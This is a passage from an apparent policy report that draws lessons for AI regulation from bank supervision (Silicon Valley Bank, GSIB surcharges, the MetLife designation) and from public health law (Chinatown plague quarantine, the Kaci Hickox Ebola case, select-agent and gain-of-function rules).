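The Fed's 2023 review blamed SVB's managers first. It also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses, had been slow to make it fix the ones they found, and had worked under rules and policies that discouraged them from acting firmly. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. It had repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test since July 2022, and its managers responded partly by switching to less conservative assumptions. AI developers that run their own capability tests could similarly change a test's assumptions after an unwelcome result.

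Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor who had voted for the 2019 changes, wanted someone outside the Fed to establish why Silicon Valley Bank collapsed before the Fed rewrote the rules. She became vice chair for supervision in 2025 and hired a consultancy, Starling, to investigate. In March 2026, she called the collapse "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). Starling's initial findings, released in September, attributed the supervisors' delays to a long-standing culture of risk aversion and unclear authority, not to the 2018 framework (Times of Oman, 2026, *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*).

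A letter to Bowman on the Senate Banking Committee's website had warned that the new review might be an effort to shift blame, since several government reviews had called deregulation a key contributor. Bowman's vote gives some reason for suspicion, though the Fed was also judging itself in 2023. According to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026), Starling's initial report mostly assesses three of those earlier reviews, so it should count as little new evidence.

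The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because Starling's main criticism concerns a later period. Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's key weaknesses by March 2022. By then the bank had been above $100 billion for months and had its larger team, so the threshold can't excuse the year of hesitation that followed. The threshold may still have done harm between 2018 and 2021, when the bank was tripling in size under a small team. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the supervisory approach for smaller regional banks had not evolved with SVB's risks.

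The lower threshold may have been worth keeping even if it would probably not have saved SVB. Suppose that holding another $14 billion in liquid assets costs a bank 0.5% of that sum a year, or $70 million, and has a one-in-four chance of preventing a failure that would cost $20 billion. The rule then averts an expected loss of $5 billion if the bank would otherwise fail, so it breaks even when the bank's yearly chance of failing is about 1.4%. That estimate is too high for a typical large bank, but not for one that has tripled in size in two years on uninsured deposits. The rule would therefore be too expensive if triggered by size alone, but might be justified if the trigger also took account of growth and funding.

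### Banks that stay just below a line

Economists can detect avoidance by looking for bunching, which means unusually many banks just under the $50 billion threshold and unusually few just over it. Without a threshold, the number of banks should fall gradually as size increases, so if banks bunch, some have probably limited their growth to stay under it.

*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) modelled banks that could limit their assets to avoid Dodd-Frank's thresholds, then estimated how costly the rules must be to produce the observed distortion in bank sizes. Suppose a bank would naturally grow to $52 billion but stops at $49.9 billion. If each extra dollar of assets would earn 1% a year, the bank gives up $21 million a year, so the rules would have to cost it at least that much. The estimated costs were substantial but significantly lower than banks' own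 estimates. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) compared banks near the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds with other banks before and after the Act. Banks just below the thresholds grew more slowly once the Act was in force.

Legislators should expect AI developers to exaggerate B in the same way. A company's willingness to shrink a training run to stay below a threshold would be better evidence of its costs than its testimony.

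Bunching below a threshold isn't always gaming, because a bank that really stays smaller would do less damage if it failed. In that case the threshold has reduced the danger as well as the measured size, but the public still loses whatever loans the bank would have made.

### Looking smaller on 31 December

Large banks have a cheaper option if the rule measures them on a single day. The eight American banks that regulators consider globally systemically important (GSIBs) must hold extra capital, called a surcharge, and the amount depends on a score.

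Under the Fed's first method, a bank calculates its share of the world total for each of twelve indicators, then multiplies it by the indicator's weight and by 10,000. A bank with 2% of the world total for an indicator weighted at 10% gets 20 points. The indicators fall into five equally weighted categories: size, connections to other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, complexity and cross-border activity. A bank with a total score of 130 or more is a GSIB. A GSIB then calculates a second score, which uses short-term wholesale funding instead of the category for hard-to-replace services, and fixed multipliers instead of world totals. Each score produces a surcharge, and the higher one applies.

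Regulators count only the 31 December value of many indicators. Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), whose study the Federal Reserve cites, found that GSIBs cut the face value of their privately traded derivatives more at year end than other American banks did. The comparison matters because all banks may trade less in late December. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021) and Behn and colleagues (2022) provide similar evidence, and the Fed concludes that some American and foreign GSIBs have reported lower amounts at year end than at other times.

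Even a small reduction in a bank's score can lower its required capital. Under the second method, the surcharge rises by half a percentage point for every 100 points, and one of these increases comes at 330. Suppose a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are) scores 340 all year but lowers its score to 325 for the last ten business days. It avoids half a percentage point of surcharge, or $5 billion in required capital, although it was no less dangerous during the rest of the year.

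In March 2026 the Fed proposed to use averages over the year. If the bank's whole score came from daily averages, ten days at 325 would lower it only to 339.4. The bank would have to stay at 325 for more than 175 of 250 business days to get below the step, which would be a real reduction in risk. For some indicators, the Fed would average only month-end values, because daily figures would be expensive to collect. If the whole score used month-end values, the bank could still avoid the step by dropping to 325 on nine of the twelve month-ends. The Fed mostly chose monthly averages for items that banks can't easily adjust for a day, such as assets that are hard to sell.

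The proposal would also make the steps smaller. If each step covered 20 points and added 0.1 percentage points, a 15-point dip could save this bank at most $1 billion.

The surcharge also shows how a score with several indicators can go wrong. The Fed meant short-term wholesale funding to make up 20% of the second score, but it has made up about 30%, partly because the Fed had little data when it set the multiplier. The formula also divides this funding by the bank's risk-weighted assets, so a bank can lower its funding score by adding risky assets. Because the multipliers are fixed, GSIBs' second scores rose by 18% in total between 2019 and 2024, while their first scores, which are relative to world totals, fell by 3%. The Fed would correct this drift once and then index the multipliers to the size of the American economy. It argues that systemic risk is inherently relative. That is reasonable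 for banks, but the argument doesn't carry over to a model that can help someone make a weapon.

### The designation of MetLife

Size thresholds were harder to apply to insurers, which can be very large without being vulnerable to runs. Dodd-Frank therefore created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up mainly of the heads of the financial regulators. The council could place an individual nonbank company under the Fed's supervision if the company's financial distress, or the nature of its business, could threaten American financial stability. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, had to agree.

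The council's 2012 guidance set out three stages for designating a company. The company first had to have at least $50 billion in assets and meet one of five other measures, such as $20 billion in debt. The council then studied information that regulators and the public already had. It asked the company for evidence only in the last stage. The threshold was a crude filter, and officials then had to give reasons for designating a particular company.

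MetLife, a life insurer with about $900 billion in assets, entered the last stage in July 2013 and submitted more than 21,000 pages. In September 2014 the council sent it a proposed decision with reasons. MetLife replied in writing and at a hearing in November. The council designated it in December by nine votes to one, with the member who had insurance expertise dissenting. MetLife complained that it never saw the council's full record, and so could not tell how the council had treated comparable companies. It still had much more opportunity to respond than Anthropic did.

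In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer overturned the designation. Her three reasons closely match the three quantities in the break-even rule.

| Quantity | What the council did | Why the judge objected |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (p) | Assumed that MetLife was in distress | Its guidance had promised to assess how vulnerable a company was |
| Loss (L) | Added up other firms' exposure to MetLife | It had not estimated their actual losses or shown that these would seriously damage the economy |
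| Burden (B) | Declined to consider the cost to MetLife | A reasonable decision had to take cost into account |

The council reasonably replied that few people before 2008 would have thought the insurer AIG likely to collapse, and that a council that waits until distress looks likely may act too late. But its own guidance had listed debt, liquidity and existing regulation as signs of vulnerability, and the council changed its approach while denying that it had. An agency may change its approach if it admits and explains the change.

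The objection about losses seems the strongest. If a bank lends MetLife $1 billion against $900 million in good collateral, the bank's exposure is $1 billion but its likely loss is closer to $100 million. Adding up exposures without subtracting collateral makes any large company look dangerous.

Whether the council had to weigh cost is a harder question. Dodd-Frank lists ten factors and then "any other risk-related factors" the council finds appropriate. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency deciding whether a regulation was "appropriate" could not ignore its cost. The council answered that Congress had said "risk-related", and that a company's compliance bill is not a risk to the financial system. The council's reading of the statute is at least as good as Collyer's. But MetLife also argued that the burden could weaken the company itself,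 and if designation makes distress more likely, that is plainly relevant to risk. As policy, ignoring B is wrong under the break-even rule.

The government appealed, then dropped the case in January 2018 under a new administration. By that October the council had released the other three companies it had designated on similar grounds. Under its 2019 guidance, the council had to try regulating risky activities across the industry first, and could designate a company only after assessing how likely it was to fall into financial distress and finding that the benefits justified the costs. In 2023, under the next administration, the council dropped all three requirements. A company's protection against a mistaken designation has therefore depended on which administration was in office. A legislature that wants officials to weigh the cost of designating an AI developer should put that requirement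 in the statute.

### What would work for AI developers

Graduated duties are the easiest part of financial regulation for AI laws to copy. If all of a law's duties start at one threshold and cost $20 million, a developer just above it saves $20 million by shrinking. If the duties are phased in over four thresholds at $5 million each, dropping below any one of them saves only $5 million, so developers have less reason to shrink.

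Adding indicators would also help, provided that meeting any one of them triggers the restrictions. Category III works this way, whereas California's test for large AI developers requires both compute and revenue. A legislature could add the number of users or a test of dangerous capability as alternatives to compute. A weighted score is less promising for now, because the Fed set one of its weights badly even with regular reports from every large bank, and nobody has comparable data on AI.

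Averaging is useful for AI measurements that go up and down, such as a company's research spending or monthly computing use. It doesn't suit a model's training compute, which a developer can't lower for a day in December because it only accumulates. Averaging also causes delay, which is worst for the fastest growers. Suppose a bank's assets at the end of five successive quarters are $70 billion, $85 billion, $100 billion, $120 billion and $145 billion. Its four-quarter average passes $100 billion two quarters after the bank itself reaches that size. If a developer's monthly computing use grew fivefold in a year, its twelve-month average would be only about half the current level and would cross a threshold roughly five months late. A better rule would cover a company as soon as one quarter is above the threshold and release it only after four quarters below.

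The three-stage process would also work well for AI, with compute as the filter and a reasoned decision for the heaviest restrictions. However, MetLife's final stage took 17 months, and a leading AI developer might release several new models in that time. An AI designation would need a much shorter timetable, and perhaps temporary duties for the company while it replies.

More than 500 American banks have failed since 2001, so economists can test which features were associated with failure and estimate a base rate for each kind of bank. Anyone choosing between 10^25 and 10^26 operations as the threshold in an AI statute has no comparable record.

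The other advantage is routine inspection. Examiners can read a bank's internal reports and question its managers every year, so the size threshold only has to set how closely they look. AI regulators are just starting to get this kind of access, and they have few people to use it. The Fed had 20 people assigned to SVB alone, while the European Commission's unit for evaluating AI models had 36 for the whole market.

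## Public health: quarantine and lists of dangerous pathogens

Public health officials restrict people who may be carrying a disease, and laboratories that work with dangerous organisms, before anyone has come to harm. A quarantine usually depends on where a person has been or whom they have met. American laboratory rules began with lists of named organisms and have been moving towards triggers based on what an experiment might produce.

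### Plague and the cordon around Chinatown

On 29 May 1900 the San Francisco board of health quarantined 12 blocks of Chinatown, where it believed nine people had died of bubonic plague. Jew Ho, a grocer who could no longer serve customers from outside the district, sued on behalf of more than 10,000 Chinese residents. The board did not know whether he was infected, but it thought he had been exposed because he was Chinese and lived in the district.

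In *Jew Ho v. Williamson* (1900), Judge William Morrow of the U.S. Circuit Court for the Northern District of California struck down the quarantine, partly because it was likely to spread plague instead of stopping it. Health officers normally isolate an infected house, ship or railway car to confine a disease to "the smallest possible number of people". The board had enclosed a whole district, including two or three blocks without a reported case, and let everyone inside mix. If the quarantine caused more infections than it prevented, L in the break-even rule was negative, and no level of suspicion could have justified it.

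Morrow also found that the board enforced the quarantine only against Chinese people. The cordon ran behind certain houses to leave out residents of other races. Morrow rejected the board's explanation that Chinese residents might infect one another. Using ancestry as the trigger produced false negatives as well as false positives, because a white resident of an infected block could go wherever he liked. Documents in *Wong Wai v. Williamson* (1900), from the U.S. Circuit Court for the Northern District of California, show that federal officials had used the same proxy when they told transport companies to refuse "Asiatics" without a certificate.

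Doctors testifying for the residents said that at most 11 bodies had shown some signs of plague and that nobody had found a living patient, but the board's doctors disagreed. Morrow personally doubted that there was any plague, but left the question to the board, which he said had a duty to act even on a suspicion. Leaving it to the board was wise, because there was an outbreak, which lasted until 1904 and killed 119 people. His ruling is defensible despite his mistake because it let the board quarantine any building it suspected. He also allowed a physician chosen by a Chinese association to attend autopsies, so the residents could check the board's evidence.

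In a hypothetical district, 40 of 10,000 residents are infected, so quarantining everyone has a precision of 0.4%. If officials instead isolate only 15 suspected houses, where 20 of the 300 occupants are infected, precision rises to almost 7%. The other 9,700 residents remain free, but 20 of them are infected, so officials must keep looking for cases and need residents to cooperate. In San Francisco, residents hid their sick and dead from inspectors. They knew that Honolulu's Chinese quarter had recently burned down during a plague campaign, and a harsh quarantine gave them another reason not to come forward.

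Five years later, in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court confirmed that states have broad power to control epidemics. It upheld a $5 fine against Henning Jacobson, who had refused a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak in Cambridge. The Court held that a state may limit individual liberty with reasonable health rules, but warned that judges could intervene if officials acted arbitrarily or went far beyond what public safety required. The city had ordered its inhabitants generally to be vaccinated, so it did not need a proxy to identify the dangerous ones. The Court suggested that the law should still exempt an adult whose health the vaccine would seriously damage.

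### A nurse without symptoms

Kaci Hickox, an American nurse, landed at Newark on 24 October 2014 after treating Ebola patients in Sierra Leone. The day before, doctors in New York had diagnosed Ebola in Craig Spencer, another returning volunteer, who had ridden the subway shortly before he fell ill. His case frightened the public, though he infected nobody.

Some forehead thermometer readings for Hickox were raised, but her first laboratory tests for Ebola were negative, according to Midpage's *Hickox v. Christie*. New Jersey held her for about 80 hours, partly in an isolation tent. An early negative test does not rule out Ebola, because a blood test may not detect the virus for up to three days after symptoms begin.

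Hickox then went to Maine, where the state asked a court to keep her at home for the rest of Ebola's 21-day incubation period (GBH 2014). The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) classed people with her kind of exposure as at "some risk". Its guidelines were recommendations that left states to decide whether to restrict such people's movements (Bangor Daily News 2014).

The CDC also said that Ebola spreads only through direct contact with the body fluids of someone who has symptoms. Maine's governor, Paul LePage, gave a precautionary answer: "We don't know what we don't know about Ebola" (Wight, 2014). That is true of any disease, so a court can't use it to decide which restrictions are excessive.

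On 30 October Judge Charles LaVerdiere temporarily ordered Hickox to accept monitoring, avoid public places, stay three feet from other people and consult health officials before leaving town. The next day, after a hearing, he still required her to accept monitoring and coordinate her travel with officials, but lifted the other main restrictions, according to FindLaw's *Maine Judge Rejects In-Home Quarantine for Ebola Nurse Kaci Hickox*. Courthouse News reported that the state had not proved by "clear and convincing evidence" that the stricter limits were necessary to protect others from infection. To meet this standard, Maine had to show why monitoring was not enough, but did not have to prove that she was infected.

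Hickox never developed symptoms and twice tested negative, according to the Portland Press Herald. What doctors already knew about transmission supports the judge's decision better than her outcome does, because most people exposed to Ebola in this way stay well. If Hickox had fallen ill, daily checks would probably have caught the illness early enough to isolate her.

She also sued New Jersey officials over the first detention. In *Hickox v. Christie* (2016), Judge Kevin McNulty of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey held that the officials were immune from her federal claims because earlier cases had not clearly established that such a quarantine was unconstitutional. He let her state-law claims continue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hickox v. Christie*. The Global Health and Human Rights Database notes in the state's favour that officials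 were still worried about an unexplained fever and had assessed Hickox individually.

The two rulings are compatible. New Jersey had ambiguous readings and held Kaci Hickox for a few days, while Maine wanted to confine her for almost two more weeks although she had no symptoms. New Jersey later settled the case by adopting new procedural protections and agreeing to quarantine people only when medically necessary (ACLU of New Jersey, *Kaci Hickox’s settlement with Christie Administration creates quarantine ‘Bill of Rights’*).

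### The least restrictive means

The Maine ruling rests on the principle of least restrictive means, under which the state may not impose a heavier measure if a lighter one would protect the public adequately. American courts have not applied this principle to every quarantine, but it corrects an easy mistake in using the break-even rule.

Suppose 1 in 500 returning health workers is infected, and an unmonitored infected worker would cause $5 million of harm on average. Daily monitoring costs $500 per worker and prevents 95% of the harm. Home confinement costs $5,000 per worker and prevents 99%.

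| Measure | Compared with | Extra cost | Extra harm averted if infected | Breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Doing nothing | $500 | $4.75 million | 0.01% |
| Confinement | Doing nothing | $5,000 | $4.95 million | 0.1% |
| Confinement | Monitoring | $4,500 | $200,000 | About 2% |

At a 0.2% probability of infection, confinement looks justified compared with doing nothing, but it is not justified compared with monitoring, because it costs ten times as much and prevents little more harm than monitoring does. Officials should therefore compare each restriction with the next lighter one.

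The same correction applies to withdrawing an AI model. In the earlier Fable example, withdrawal cost $10 million a day and broke even at a probability of about 15%. Suppose an emergency filter could have removed 90% of the danger at little cost while the model stayed online. Withdrawal would then have averted an additional $5.5 million in harm a day, rather than $55 million, and the break-even probability would have been about 65%. Which probability applies depends on whether engineers could have built the filter quickly enough, and officials should have to address that question before they order a shutdown.

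### How the select agent list works

The United States controls the most dangerous organisms through the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC runs with the Department of Agriculture. Its regulations list about 60 viruses, bacteria, toxins and other agents, such as Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. A laboratory that wants to possess one must register, secure it, keep records, accept inspections and report any theft, loss or release. The FBI checks everyone who will have access.

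A scientist can read a list of dangerous pathogens and know whether the rules apply, without having to predict how an official will judge an experiment. Scientists can also seek to correct false positives by applying to exclude weakened strains. Officials publish the exclusions they grant, so one laboratory's successful application helps others. The European Commission has published nothing comparable for AI developers that rebut its compute presumption.

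The list's main weakness is false negatives. Officials must review it at least every two years, but they can only add organisms that someone has thought about. In 2003 scientists identified the virus that causes SARS, but officials did not add it to the list until 2012. The regulations cover genetically modified versions of listed agents, but a researcher who makes an unlisted virus more dangerous may create something that no entry covers.

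In 2022, Boston University scientists altered the Covid virus and tested the result on mice. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, rebuked the university for not seeking permission. The altered virus was less lethal than the original, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022). Federal officials had missed an experiment they wanted to examine, though it probably would not have caused a catastrophe. But nobody could be sure of the result beforehand, which is why officials review experiments in advance.

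### From named organisms to expected results

American policy for federally funded research has gradually moved away from lists of pathogens. Akst, in *Risky Research Review*, described a 2012 policy that required agencies to review studies involving any of 15 pathogens and toxins. A policy announced in May 2024 used a longer list for one category of research and added a second category for work that scientists could reasonably expect to create a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, whether or not the starting organism was listed.

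Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than the old guidance. He complained that the government would tell the public little about the research it reviewed.

That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump ordered its replacement the day before, so scientists never saw how well it worked. His executive order targeted research that enhances an agent's ability to cause disease or spread, and listed activities that could have "significant societal consequences", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order required agencies to suspend funding for such work until a new policy was ready.

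That policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026 and describes itself as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. It covers seven outcomes:

- making an agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- helping it survive or spread
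- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making hosts more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Research is "dangerous gain-of-function", and ineligible for federal money, if it could seriously harm society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes. Research that only has the potential to achieve one needs a review by a new independent body, which should finish within 90 days where practicable. "Potential" means experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood".

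The definition of a biological agent is so broad that it includes microorganisms that spoil food, so whether the policy covers an experiment depends on two judgements, about what the experiment might produce and how bad the consequences would be. A proposal moves from review to prohibition when its risk rises from "non-trivial" to "substantial", but the policy quantifies neither term. Lipsitch, who supports tighter controls, cannot predict whether errors of leniency or strictness will be more common. He now says that the ways officials could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

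The select agent rules remain in force alongside the new policy and still matter because they also apply to private laboratories. The new policy covers only researchers, institutions and agencies involved with federal funding. According to the policy, covering everyone would require legislation. It also exempts purely computational work unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. A scientist may therefore use AI to design a new virus without a review, but needs one before making a virus that could have a listed outcome. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor the combination of AI and biology.

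NIH is considering a similar change to its older safety guidelines, which apply to research that uses a particular technique, recombinant or synthetic genetic material. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to cover all biological hazards and remove unnecessary requirements for low-risk research. A trigger based on technique leads to the same kind of error as a list, because a natural microbe can be deadly and an engineered one harmless.

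### What the reviews stopped and what they missed

The best evidence on false positives comes from 2025, when NIH searched its existing grants for work that met the executive order's definition. It suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for research on tuberculosis, according to the Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for such research. In a letter, NIH's deputy director identified another 172 awards for possible suspension.

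Twelve of the suspended tuberculosis awards fell under the outcome of making an agent resist treatment. Biologists often study how bacteria resist a drug in order to find a better one, so the definition can cover routine experiments as well as dangerous ones. *The Washington Post* reported that the deputy director had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers considered safe. If the reviewers were right, at least about a quarter of the suspensions were false positives. Forty organisations complained in a letter published by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) that some of the halted experiments had been standard practice for more than 40 years.

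These groups represent the people who lost funding, so they have a reason to emphasise the harm. But the potential loss is large. Tuberculosis kills about 1.3 million people a year, or 25,000 a week. If a project had a 1% chance of leading to a treatment that prevented a tenth of those deaths, delaying the treatment by a week would cause 25 more deaths on average. Officials who count only a laboratory's lost grant will badly underestimate B.

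There is much less evidence on how many dangerous experiments the reviews have caught. Nobody has published how many of the 2025 suspensions independent experts thought were justified. In 2016, an NIH committee had concerns about coronavirus experiments proposed for a laboratory in Wuhan but let them proceed without deeper checks, according to emails obtained by an advocacy group (U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*). The emails are evidence of a weak review but do not establish that the experiments caused any harm.

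The 2026 policy could produce better data. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals meet the definitions, and the review body may randomly audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. If eight of those answers were wrong, a 25% audit would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them.

Audits also affect how scientists answer. A scientist who wrongly answers no may lose federal funding for up to five years. Suppose that would cost a laboratory $5 million, while a 90-day review would cost it $50,000. If the chance of an audit is one in four, the laboratory saves money on average by asking for a review whenever it sees more than a 4% chance that officials would disagree with a negative answer. Fewer dangerous experiments would escape review, but the review body would also receive many harmless ones, and the policy gives scientists no way to appeal a rejection.

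### Lists, compute and tests of function

The select agent list and a compute threshold are both easy to apply, but they go out of date because neither measures what a new organism or model can do. Experts consider how dangerous each organism is before listing it, whereas a compute threshold covers models that nobody has examined. The share of covered items that are dangerous should therefore be much higher for the list, so the list can support heavier duties.

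Like a capability threshold, a rule about experimental outcomes is closer to the danger than a list of pathogens is, but people can disagree about whether a particular case meets it. These disputes should be easier to settle for AI, provided that outsiders get access to the model, because evaluators can test a finished model directly and others can repeat the tests. A biologist usually has to forecast the result before doing an experiment, and cannot ethically test whether a new virus spreads between people.

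### Making a mistaken restriction cheaper

A quarantine has a natural end because exposed people who stay healthy become less likely to be infected as time passes. If 1 in 500 exposed people is infected, and 60% of infected people would show symptoms by the tenth day, someone still healthy on that day has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of being infected. After 21 days officials can release everyone without symptoms. AI models have no incubation period, and a model that sits unused on a server for three weeks is just as dangerous afterwards. A time-limited restriction therefore helps only if people use the time to test the model, improve its safeguards or repair the systems it could attack.

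Even so, a short hold can be worthwhile when a ban is not. In the earlier 200-model example, banning the release of 27 harmless models cost $8.1 billion, at $300 million each, while banning 3 dangerous ones averted $3 billion in losses. Suppose the state instead holds each of these models for 30 days, at a cost of $30 million per model, and then bans those that fail its tests. The tests catch 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly fail 10% of the harmless ones. The cost of restricting harmless models falls to about $1.5 billion, and the policy averts $2.4 billion in losses. The policy would still be barely worthwhile if each hold cost twice as much.

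The hold must end unless officials justify extending it. Trump's 2025 order called for a new research policy within 120 days, but the policy took more than 14 months. Even then, the suspension of potentially dangerous research was to continue until agencies had issued guidance and set up the reviews. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November 2026 as the planned implementation date. A restriction that lasts until officials finish their own work gives them little reason to hurry. If it lapsed on a fixed date, they would bear some of the consequences of delay.

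Supporting people in quarantine also reduces the harm from mistakes. In October 2014 New York promised to replace the lost wages of quarantined health workers whose employers would not pay them. Such payments mostly move the cost from workers to taxpayers, but they can prevent further losses, such as eviction, and make people less likely to hide their exposure. They also make the state consider a cost it could otherwise ignore.

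For a withheld AI model, the closest equivalent would be a daily payment to the developer that begins if testing runs past a deadline of, say, 30 days, whatever the result. Paying from the first day would reward companies for building models that need to be held, while paying only when a model is cleared would give officials a financial reason not to clear it. A delayed payment largely avoids both problems, though the state would need a way to stop developers from prolonging the tests themselves. A cheaper option is to provide free government testers and computing, so that small developers do not wait longer than large ones.

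These payments would not reach the developer's customers. People in quarantine need food and medicine delivered, and the nearest equivalent for customers is supervised access, like the limited preview of GPT-5.6. Supervised access would also give testers some evidence of how the model behaves in real work, which a complete shutdown cannot provide.
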